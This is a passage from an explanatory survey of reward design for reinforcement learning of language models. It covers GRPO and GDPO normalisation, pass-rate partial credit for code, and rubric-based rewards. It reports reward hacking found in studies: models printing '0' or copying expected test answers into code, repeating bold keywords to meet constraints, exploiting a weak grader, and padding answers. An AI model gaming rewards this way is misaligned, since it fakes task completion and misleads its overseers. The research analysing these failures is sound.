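| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

During training, the version without the division earned about as much correctness reward as GDPO and more than ordinary GRPO, but its format reward never improved. On the benchmark, its accuracy was slightly below GRPO's.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability, but the different reward ranges suggest a more specific cause. If four outputs differ only in format and half are right, their rewards lie 0.5 above or below the average. If they differ only in correctness and half get the maximum, their rewards lie 3 above or below it. Dividing by each group's standard deviation would give both groups advantages of about ±0.87. Without that division, the format group has only a sixth as much influence as the correctness group.

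This is stalled learning, because a correct call earns more in the right format than in the wrong one. The two requirements also don't conflict, since models trained with GDPO did better on both.

In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same kind of task with ordinary GRPO. The format reward began to rise quickly only after correctness had levelled off, at 25 to 30 steps. In the mathematics runs, by contrast, the models first learned to be brief and lost correctness as they did. A model may therefore do poorly on either correctness or presentation, depending on which reward gives it more to learn from at the start.

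### Reducing the weight of a nearly satisfied term

He et al. argue that a reward becomes less useful as the outputs approach its maximum, because the differences that remain are mostly noise. Under GRPO, this noise enters the total and can hide a small improvement in another term. GDPO can make the problem worse, because it scales tiny differences up to the size of large ones.

SAW gives each reward a weight proportional to its standard deviation divided by its mean, calculated over the batch. A reward that nearly every output earns has a high mean and a small spread, so its weight is low. These calculations added less than 3% to training time, compared with about 159% to 189% for an earlier approach that directly compares the rewards' effects on the network.

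Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each of GDPO's separate advantages by (1 − s)^γ instead. Here s is how far the batch's average reward has come from its minimum (0) to its maximum (1), and γ controls how strongly the weight falls. Applied to the late group of 16 answers above, with γ at 0.75, the methods give these advantages before the final rescaling:

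| Answer | GDPO | GDPO with SAW | Saturation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | +1.93 | +2.98 | +1.38 |
| Correct but long | −2.07 | +1.95 | +0.88 |
| Wrong but short | −0.31 | −0.91 | −0.42 |

Both methods now reinforce the correct long answer. In this group, 15 of 16 answers are short and 4 are correct, so the saturation-aware weights are (1/16)^0.75 ≈ 0.13 for length and (12/16)^0.75 ≈ 0.81 for correctness. Wang and colleagues derive the value of the exponent γ at which an advantage changes sign. For the correct long answer, that value is about 0.32.

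They compared the methods on a 7B model with a stricter length reward, which is full up to 1,024 tokens and falls to zero at 2,048. The first three columns are average rewards on problems similar to those in training, and the last is accuracy averaged over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Correctness | Length | Sum | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 0.419 | 0.746 | 47.8% |
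| GRPO | 0.296 | 0.973 | 1.269 | 33.2% |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 1.445 | 42.6% |
| GDPO with SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 | 1.437 | 47.4% |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 | 1.456 | 49.9% |

The saturation-aware method raised benchmark accuracy by more than seven points over GDPO, but the sum of the two rewards hardly changed. It mostly traded some length reward for correctness, and its benchmark answers averaged 856 tokens, compared with 487 for GDPO. A designer who cares more about correctness would prefer this result, but it doesn't show that GDPO failed to maximise the reward as written.

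GRPO's sum was much lower, possibly because its learning had stalled. But that run also had a format reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model, which could explain some of the difference.

Another weakness of the saturation-aware weights is that they depend on the distance to the highest possible reward, which may be out of reach. If no policy could solve more than half the problems, correctness would keep a high weight long after the model had stopped improving. Scoring errors have a similar effect because they make a satisfied term look unsatisfied. But in single training runs where Wang and colleagues set 30% of the length rewards to zero, the saturation-aware models lost only 2 to 3 points of correctness, while GDPO lost 5.9.

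### Do GDPO's gains hold up?

Other teams have compared GRPO and GDPO, with mixed results. The scores below are percentages, and the benchmarks differ between teams:

| Team and task | Model size | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, tool calling | 1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, tool calling | 3B | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| He and colleagues, tool calling | 1.5B | 32.6 | 33.8 |
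| He and colleagues, tool calling | 3B | 36.3 | 35.6 |

He and colleagues therefore reproduced the gain with the smaller model but not with the larger one. Adding SAW to GDPO gave the best score at both sizes, although at 3B the margin over the best score without SAW was only 0.19 points.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between GRPO and GDPO on programming tasks in models of 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B. At 7B, GDPO averaged 48.9% and GRPO averaged 47.3%. The paper's own method, also called CorrGRPO, scored higher than both at every size and reached 51.5% at 7B.

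Hu and colleagues also diagnose the problem differently. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which depends on how much each reward varies and how closely the rewards move together. A reward with a large numerical range can dominate that standard deviation, even if it is only weakly related to the other rewards. CorrGRPO keeps the total but divides by a number that depends on the correlations between the rewards, not on their ranges.

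In the two-answer example, CorrGRPO still gives the same advantages whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. With totals of 0 and 1, only one reward varies, and the advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. With totals of 0 and 2, the two rewards are perfectly correlated, so CorrGRPO treats the second as a repeat of the first and again gives −0.5 and +0.5. CorrGRPO therefore scored higher than GDPO on these programming tasks even though it doesn't separate these two cases, a distinction GDPO was designed to restore.

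CorrGRPO only multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same factor, so it never changes which of two answers in the group gets the higher advantage. A correct long answer and a wrong short one would still tie. CorrGRPO might help with the tool-calling failure, where one group had too little influence, but putting correctness first would still require changing the reward or its weights. Hu and colleagues compared it with GDPO only on programming, and combining the two gave no clear gain.

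Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, proposed the same separate normalisation for models that identify aircraft, flowers and cars in photographs. It improved accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 points over GRPO. Together, these results suggest that separate normalisation often helps a little, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the task and the model.

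### When the requirements really conflict

If another training method improves every reward term at once, the neglect of one term was avoidable. On AIME, the 7B model trained with GDPO was more accurate than the one trained with GRPO and also had fewer answers over the length limit, so at least part of GRPO's lost accuracy was not necessary to keep answers short. A real trade-off is more likely when every method that improves one term makes another worse.

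Much of the shortening in the mathematics experiments did not reduce accuracy. Across the five benchmarks, GRPO cut the share of the 7B model's answers over the limit from 54.2% to 0.9%, while average accuracy went from 68.0% to 68.3%. Accuracy fell mainly on AIME, where the untrained model went over the limit in 85.6% of its answers. The stricter limit used by Wang and colleagues reduced accuracy more. On AIME, accuracy fell from 50% for the untrained model to 28.3% with their best method, which suggests that some of these problems need more tokens than the limit allows.

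Whether brevity and correctness conflict also depends on the task. When Zhu and colleagues made their image models write longer reasoning, accuracy fell. Adding a reward for short reasoning raised accuracy on aircraft images from 76.3% to 78.5%. When He and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, its summaries became both better and more concise.

Hu and colleagues trained agents with one reward for completing a user's task and another for resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool results. These rewards can conflict, because an agent that avoids tools is hard to attack in this way but can't do much of its work. GRPO training reduced a 7B agent's success at ordinary tasks on a separate benchmark from 64.75% to 30%, while CorrGRPO reduced it only to 59.75%. The combined score for usefulness and security was 42% before training, 31.4% after GRPO and 47.9% after CorrGRPO.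 GRPO therefore reduced usefulness much more than security required.

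## Programs that pass some of their tests

A programming problem usually comes with a set of tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should print. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test, so the test suite is a conjunctive specification, often with around a hundred terms. Running the tests also gives the share that the program passes, called the *pass rate*, which provides partial credit with no extra work from the designer. Several teams have used the pass rate to train language models on problems where correct programs are too rare to learn from.

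The pass rate can be a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. Suppose the task is to read a whole number and print "yes" if it is prime and "no" if it isn't. If the tests are the numbers from 2 to 100, a program that always prints "no" would pass about 75% of them, because 74 of the 99 numbers aren't prime. A program that checks for divisors properly but capitalizes its answers as "Yes" and "No" would fail every test, even though the mistake takes only a few seconds to fix.

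### The same models with two rewards

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the same three models with the pass rate as the reward and with an all-or-nothing reward, keeping all other settings the same. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B reason at length before they answer, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not. The models wrote Python solutions to competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, with 3,521 problems for training and 403 for testing. Each run had 768 updates, and each update used 16 programs for each of 64 problems, for a total of about 786,000 programs per run.

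Most runs used GRPO. For the DeepSeek model, the team also tried RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the *other* programs in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. These are the percentages of test problems solved with one program and with at least one of 16:

| Model and algorithm | One program: all-or-nothing | One program: pass rate | Any of 16: all-or-nothing | Any of 16: pass rate |
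|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one program, the two rewards gave scores within 0.3 points of each other except on Qwen3-4B, where the all-or-nothing reward gave a score 2.2 points higher. With 16 programs, the all-or-nothing reward gave scores about two points higher every time.

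A two-point lead is small on 403 problems. For the DeepSeek model under GRPO, it means 231 problems solved instead of 224. The two models differed on 23 problems, of which the all-or-nothing model solved 15 and the pass-rate model solved 8. If each model had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those 23, a split at least this uneven would come up about one time in five. The results are therefore better evidence that training on the pass rate doesn't help than that it does harm.

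Under GRPO, the pass-rate model was clearly ahead early in training, but the lead faded. Under RLOO, its early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in partial credit when few programs pass every test.

The two DeepSeek models ended up able to solve nearly the same training problems, even though partial credit ought to matter most on problems a model can't learn from an all-or-nothing reward. Both models solved 2,650 problems at least once, and neither solved 774. Of the remaining 97, one model solved 52 and the other solved 45.

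The team also tried two refinements on the DeepSeek model. The first, an idea from Xiaomi's MiMo model, gave harder tests more weight and scored 40.4% with one program and 55.3% with 16. The second trained on the pass rate for the first 256 updates and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. It scored 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as the all-or-nothing reward alone. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier system called DELTA used the same kind of warm-up on synthetic tasks to help models learn new algorithms. On these more ordinary problems, the warm-up made no lasting difference.

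### Failed programs that pull in different directions

Li and colleagues found that, among groups where the rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained three or more different pass rates, and nearly half of the programs in them passed some tests but not others. The pass rate therefore adds information, whereas it would add little if programs tended to pass either all their tests or none.

They then looked at what the model learned from groups in which every program failed. They took an early version of the pass-rate model and 392 problems on which none of its 16 programs passed every test. For each problem, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a correct program. One small GRPO update from the 16 failed programs hardly changed the model's probability of producing the correct program. When they added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group, the probability of the original rose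 noticeably with both the pass-rate reward and the all-or-nothing reward.

The team also made a separate update for each failed program. Within the same group, some updates made the correct program more likely and others made it less likely, which cancelled out much of their effect.

In one example, the problem is to replace every number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. One program divided very large integers and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another was closer to the correct solution but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. Training therefore reinforced the slow program and discouraged the one that only needed its error fixed.

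To find out how common this is, the team had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct one and a small patch would plausibly fix it, and as harmful if it used a different algorithm, was too slow, or merely fitted the tests. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful program had a higher pass rate than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 groups, the update reinforced at least one harmful program and discouraged at least one helpful one.

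The second figure depends heavily on the judge. When the team varied the instructions and also used GPT-5.4 as a judge, the share of groups with such a conflict ranged from 21.5% to 57.5%. The share of reversals was steadier, at 29% to 37%. In nearly two thirds of the mixed groups, the best helpful program had a pass rate at least as high as the best harmful one, so the pass rate is a noisy measure of progress but still has some value.

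The probe has a weakness too, because it tracks only one correct program, written by another model. If the policy were moving towards a different correct algorithm, that program's probability might not rise, and the judge might label the new attempts harmful. Adding a rewritten copy of the program would almost automatically make the original more likely. I give more weight to the final scores than to the probe, though both support the same conclusion.

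A slow program that fails some tests may even be the best choice when the reward is the fraction of tests passed. For illustration, say a slow algorithm always passes 84% of the tests, while a fast one passes all of them with probability p and otherwise has a bug and passes only 20%. The fast algorithm earns p + 0.2(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 0.84 only if p is above 0.8. A model that gets the fast algorithm right 60% of the time averages 0.68, so it earns more by writing the slow one, which never fully solves the problem. The slow program is therefore a partial optimum unless practice could raise p above 0.8.

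### Programs that print "0"

Partial credit does more damage when a program can earn it without attempting the problem. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran, which have far less public code to learn from than Python. A model that barely knows a language writes many programs that don't run, so rewarding it for ones that do seems reasonable. In one experiment with Lua, a program earned 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for running without an error but printing a wrong answer.

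During training, the average reward from the 0.2 credit rose faster than the reward from full solutions. The models often called their answer a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem, for instance one that only printed a fixed string such as "0".

The trained models, all based on Qwen3-4B, solved these percentages of problems with one attempt:

| Training | LiveCodeBench in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems in Lua |
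|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With the 0.2 credit, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With the 0.2 credit, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

The LiveCodeBench scores are less conclusive than they look, because two more runs without the credit scored 19.87 and 21.58. The result is clearer on the 105 held-out problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The model trained without the credit solved about 26 of them on an average attempt, and the other two models solved about 14 and 16.

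Printing "0" was attractive because it earns 0.2 every time. A genuine attempt earns 1 if it is right, 0.2 if it runs but is wrong, and 0 if it crashes, so it earns more on average only if the chance of being right is more than a quarter of the chance of crashing. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time and crashes 50% of the time averages 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18, which is less than it would earn by printing "0".

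On a problem that the model has no chance of solving, a genuine attempt can never earn more than printing "0". The best policy under this reward is therefore to attempt the problems that the model has some chance of solving and print "0" for the rest. Printing "0" is a partial optimum for those remaining problems, but it is a sign of stalled learning if the model could have learned to solve them.

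Lowering the credit from 0.2 to 0.01 would not necessarily have fixed this, because GRPO can cancel out the reduction, as it can with changes to the length weight in the mathematics experiments. If 8 of a group's 32 programs run and none is correct, those 8 get an advantage of about +1.7 with either credit, the same as if they had solved the problem. A smaller credit makes a difference only in groups with at least one fully correct program, which are rare early in training.

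Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried a reward for passing only the public tests, which the model can see in the problem statement. Models tended to copy the expected answers into the program, so the team went back to the all-or-nothing reward for its main results.

### Learning from one success in a thousand

The all-or-nothing reward worked even though the model rarely succeeded at first. Before training, Qwen3-4B wrote a correct Fortran program in only 158 of about 172,000 attempts, or 0.09%, slightly below the 1 in 1,024 success rate in the earlier ten-term example. During one training pass through the same 5,369 problems, with 32 attempts at each, it wrote 11,400 correct programs. Its score on the Fortran version of LiveCodeBench rose from 0% to 15%.

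At the starting rate, at most 158 of the 5,369 groups, or under 3%, would have contained a success. Every reward was zero for the first several updates. But the starting rate is an average, and a few problems that were much easier than the rest were probably enough for training to start working. Once the model has learned from these to read input and declare variables properly, it can begin to solve many others.

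For Fortran, the team also added a paragraph of advice to the prompt, such as to count array positions from 1, not 0. It left this advice out of the final tests, so the scores measure what the model had learned. Advice in a prompt can make the first successes more likely without giving the model a second way to earn reward.

Training with the all-or-nothing reward also taught the model to write programs that run, which is what the 0.2 credit was for. In a sample of OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. A program with a syntax error can't pass any tests, so a reward for passing them all already favours programs that run.

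However, two smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, did not improve. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues suggest that the Codeforces problems may have been too hard for them. Size can't be the whole explanation, because SmolLM3, also with 3 billion parameters, improved from 1% to 8% on LiveCodeBench in Lua.

Easier problems are another way to produce early successes. The team trained Qwen3-4B on a set of basic exercises and compared it with training on Codeforces problems. These are the LiveCodeBench scores:

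| Training problems | Lua | Julia | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Basic exercises | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| Codeforces | 23% | 22% | 15% |

The basic exercises helped in two of the three languages, but much less than harder problems did. They might still be a useful first stage for a model that can't solve any Codeforces problems, and the reward could stay all-or-nothing throughout.

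### Many easy tests and a few hard ones

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, also found that the plain pass rate can be worse than an all-or-nothing reward, but they trace this to a fault that a designer can correct. Most test suites consist largely of easy tests. In 53% of the problems in a collection called TACO, more than nine tenths of the tests were easy, meaning that Qwen3-8B already passed each of them over 80% of the time. The figures for two other collections were 57% and 58%. A program can therefore get a high pass rate without passing any of the tests that the model still has to learn to pass.

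Their method, VeRPO, gives each test a weight of about

e^(−2ρ) / N

where ρ is the share of the model's current programs that pass the test, and N is roughly the number of tests with a similar ρ. The top of the fraction makes hard tests worth more. Dividing by N prevents a large number of similar tests from dominating the total.

Suppose a problem has 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard tests, which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. Their rewards would be:

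| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| VeRPO weights | 0.135 | 0.41 |

Before the division, a hard test has a weight of 0.67 and an easy one has 0.15. The higher weight of a hard test isn't enough to put B ahead, because there are ten times as many easy tests. After the division, the easy tests are worth 0.15 in total and the hard ones 0.67.

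It isn't obvious that B deserves the higher reward, since it fails half of the tests that nearly every other program passes. The case for B is stronger in a second example from Wang and colleagues, which has 100 easy tests and one hard one. There, program B passes the hard test and 90 easy ones, while the average program passes 95 easy ones. B's reward is therefore below the group average, both when the reward is the pass rate and when tests are weighted only by difficulty. Training would then make programs like B rarer, even though few programs pass the hard test. VeRPO's weights give B an advantage of +0.53.

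VeRPO adds this partial credit to an all-or-nothing reward. The team trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 problems and allowed up to four attempts at each, with the test results shown after every attempt. These are the percentages solved on two of the harder benchmarks:

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, ordinary GRPO | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Pass rate | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 30.3 | 35.2 |
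| VeRPO weights | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| VeRPO weights and all-or-nothing | 33.1 | 40.4 |

The plain pass rate did slightly worse than the all-or-nothing reward, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results. Adding an all-or-nothing reward to the plain pass rate raised the Codeforces score from 29.4% to more than 35%, so a good part of the improvement doesn't depend on the weights.

Partial credit contributed 5.8 points of the full method's 8.8-point lead on Codeforces when added to VeRPO's all-or-nothing component. The rest came from that component, which gives a smaller reward when a solution takes more attempts and scored 34.7% when used alone in training. VeRPO's lead over ordinary GRPO was smaller when averaged over all the benchmarks, at 3.1 points with four attempts and 1.3 points with one.

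Li and colleagues found that weighting tests by difficulty did not help. They sorted the tests into three fixed levels, using results from three models, and did not correct for the number of tests at each level. VeRPO recalculates its weights for each group of programs, so a test loses weight as the policy learns to pass it. The two teams also used different models and problems, and nobody has compared the two weightings in the same setting, so it is hard to say which of these differences matters.

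### Credit up to the first failure

In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count the tests that a program passes before its first failure, divide by the number of tests, and square the result. A program that passes the first 8 of 10 tests and fails the ninth earns 0.64, instead of the 0.8 it would earn without squaring. Squaring shifts the reward towards the later tests. The first test adds 0.01, the ninth 0.17 and the tenth 0.19.

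Stopping at the first failure may matter more than squaring. Suppose a program can pass 84 of 100 tests and the tests run in random order. On average, it passes 84/17, or about five, before its first failure, so its credit is about 0.05 before squaring. In the prime-number task, the program that always prints "no" would pass about 3 of 99 tests before its first failure. When the tests are in random order, this reward is therefore much closer to all-or-nothing than the pass rate is.

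If the tests run from small inputs to large ones, a slow program could pass the first 84 of 100 and then time out. It would earn 0.84 before squaring and 0.71 after. The order of the tests is therefore part of the reward specification, and a designer who ignores it may give a high reward to brute-force solutions.

The team compared three rewards on a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-2507. The scores are percentages of problems solved in one attempt on two versions of LiveCodeBench:

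| Reward | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.7 | 55.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 64.2 | 55.4 |
| Share passed before the first failure | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| The same share, squared | 70.4 | 61.6 |

Partial credit helped here even without squaring, by 4.0 and 4.5 points. This appears to conflict with the results from Li and colleagues.

The training prompts may explain some of the difference. In nearly half of them, the model had to revise one of its own earlier programs, and about 91% of those programs were wrong. With eight attempts per prompt, many prompts would produce no correct revision, and the model would learn nothing from them under the all-or-nothing reward. Fu and colleagues note that successful corrections are rare when the prompt contains no information about what went wrong, and they left out more than half of those prompts for this reason.

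The all-or-nothing result is also a weak baseline, because the model trained with that reward barely improved on the untrained one. Each score is an average of 16 evaluation runs, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Even so, the choice of reward seems to have mattered more than the revision prompts. A model trained with the squared reward and no revision prompts scored 67.0% and 58.0%, higher than the model with the prompts and the all-or-nothing reward.

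### When partial credit is worth having

How much partial credit can add depends on how often the model already succeeds on each problem. With 16 attempts at a problem, the chance that all of them fail is:

| Success rate on the problem | Chance that all 16 fail |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

When the model's success rate on a problem is above about 20%, there is almost always a correct program for an all-or-nothing reward to reinforce. In the study by Li and colleagues, the model solved about 77% of the training problems at least once. In VeRPO's setting, by contrast, 60% to 70% of groups of programs had identical rewards under the all-or-nothing reward, so the model learned nothing from them. VeRPO kept this share below 25% for most of training. Some of the groups with identical rewards probably contained only correct programs, and partial credit doesn't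 help in those cases.

A low success rate does not by itself justify partial credit. The Fortran model started at 0.09% and learned well without it. The distribution of successes across problems matters as well as the average, because a model that solves a few problems fairly often can build on them, while one that solves every problem once in a thousand attempts has very little to start from.

The pass rate is less useful when nearly all the tests are easy, because differences in it then mostly come from slips on tests the model already knows how to pass. Giving more weight to rarely passed tests, as VeRPO does, can help in that case. If a suite has only a few tests of similar difficulty, VeRPO's weights are nearly equal and its partial credit is close to the plain pass rate.

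The most avoidable mistake is to reward something that a program can achieve while ignoring the problem. A designer can check for this before training by using the proposed reward to score a few trivial programs, such as an empty one and one that always prints "0". With the 0.2 credit in Lua, the program that prints "0" would have earned 0.2 on almost every problem. If the untrained model's genuine attempts average less than that, training will probably favour the trivial program.

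## Answers that meet every listed criterion and miss the task

The Lua program that printed "0" earned only a fifth of the full reward. If the list of requirements leaves something out, an equally empty answer can earn the full reward. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. The prompt asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also asks for at least 972 words, at least six highlighted passages, the word "interview" at least five times, and four other keywords. The trained model wrote the five keywords in bold over and over.

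A long enough string of bold keywords satisfies all of these constraints. The correct answer is that the shop should cut its price by 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan, but the reward did not depend on giving that answer. The failure comes from an incomplete reward specification rather than stalled learning.

### Following the constraints instead of the request

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new kinds of constraint for training, each with a short program that checks it, and added the 25 kinds from an older benchmark called IFEval. They attached several constraints to each ordinary request and trained models with GRPO on a weighted sum of the constraints met. These are the results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

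| Test | Before | Constraints only | Constraints and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (kinds of constraint used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (new kinds of constraint) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of general answers) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Training on constraints alone made the model much better at following them, including kinds absent from its training, but its score for general answers fell by more than a third. Its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so the large drop did not extend to all its abilities.

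The team also asked GPT-4.1 to rate answers to the benchmark prompts with the constraints removed from the prompt. It rated the answers from before training higher. Some loss of quality is unavoidable here, since a summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will not be very good. But AlpacaEval's requests have no such constraints added, so satisfying them doesn't explain the drop there.

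To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a quality score from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. An answer that meets at least one constraint gains 1 point if its quality score is above a threshold and loses 0.5 otherwise. Suppose a request has three constraints worth 1 point each. A poor answer that meets all three now earns 2.5, and a good answer that meets two earns 3. A good answer that meets none still earns 0, so the model can't get the bonus without meeting at least one constraint.

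The quality score recovered about 84% of the loss on AlpacaEval, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. The two requirements may compete, though shorter training may also explain some of the smaller gain. The run with the quality score lasted 1,100 updates with 8 samples per prompt, while the team usually used about 2,000 updates with 16 samples.

### Rubrics that reward mentioning things

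Programs can't check most of what people want from an answer, so designers often use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt, and have a language model judge which criteria each answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on such rubrics for medical and science questions, once with a weak model as the grader and once with a strong one. A panel of three leading models from different companies, which wasn't used in training, checked the results.

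The weak grader made many mistakes, and the policy learned to exploit them. At regular intervals, the team checked the criteria for which answers had newly started to earn credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. In about a third of all wrongly credited cases, the answer was a partial solution to a single criterion, supplying only one of its two required parts.

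A better grader can't correct the list itself. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the *original* model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
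| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only the completeness of the answers improved. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than every way it could be bloated, misleading or wrong. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The share of "contains" criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria met fell slightly.

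The evidence has some weaknesses. Each setting had a single training run, and all the judges were language models. The judges without the rubric were also instructed to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The effect was smaller on questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

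### Is the list at fault, or the sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal but attributes it to how the reward combines the criteria. Under a weighted sum, a policy can offset the points it loses for missing an emergency by adding easy advice, such as a reminder to drink water.

The experiments used a 4B model and two scores from HealthBench. *Coverage*, the kind of score that training raises, is the share of credit earned on criteria written for each case. *Appropriateness* uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on and training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on a summed reward wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

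The team then changed how the reward combined the criteria:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten as a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
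| One overall grade for the original list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

A *failure clause* is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for a whole group of criteria. The full method, with two to five rewritten groups per prompt, raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the sum. Most of that gain came from grouping the criteria without rewording them. A length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved appropriateness, so length was not the whole problem.

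The sum is therefore partly responsible, but even the best of these rewards left the model about 17 points below where it started. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this is because the reward still adds up the groups, so extra material still earns points. But the version with a single group has nothing to add up and did no better, which is evidence against that explanation. A longer answer is more likely to satisfy every criterion on a list, so even an all-or-nothing reward favours length if no criterion penalises it. In the single-group version, about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers also received identical rewards, which left the model little to learn from.

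An incomplete list of criteria would explain the remaining loss, but the results don't prove it. The failure clauses were meant to supply some of the missing terms, yet removing them lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, about as much as the results varied between runs.

The team also found a way to see the problem before training. They made small edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed, in percentage points:

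| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Name an extra item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

The last two edits barely change the reward, although both could harm a patient. With failure clauses, recommending the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points. This check is like scoring a program that prints "0", but it can also reveal what the list omits.

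An incomplete list makes answers worse in some domains but not others. Training on a summed rubric lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 points in writing. The reason for the gain in writing is unclear, and whether science answers got worse depends on the judge. When two models compared science answers without a rubric, one chose the untrained model's answer in about 1% of pairs and the other in about 90%. In medicine, both chose the untrained model's answer more often, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

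### Right answers from wrong programs

Sometimes the missing requirement is that the learner reach its answer in the right way. In *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019) trained models to answer questions about tables by writing short programs. The reward was 1 if the program's output was correct and 0 otherwise.

One table lists nations by their Olympic medals, and the question is which nation won the most silver. The answer is the USA. A program that finds the nation with the most silver medals returns this answer, but so do a program that finds the nation with the most gold and one that picks the nation ranked first. All three earn a reward of 1. If the USA were missing from the table, the first program would correctly answer China, while the other two would answer Great Britain.

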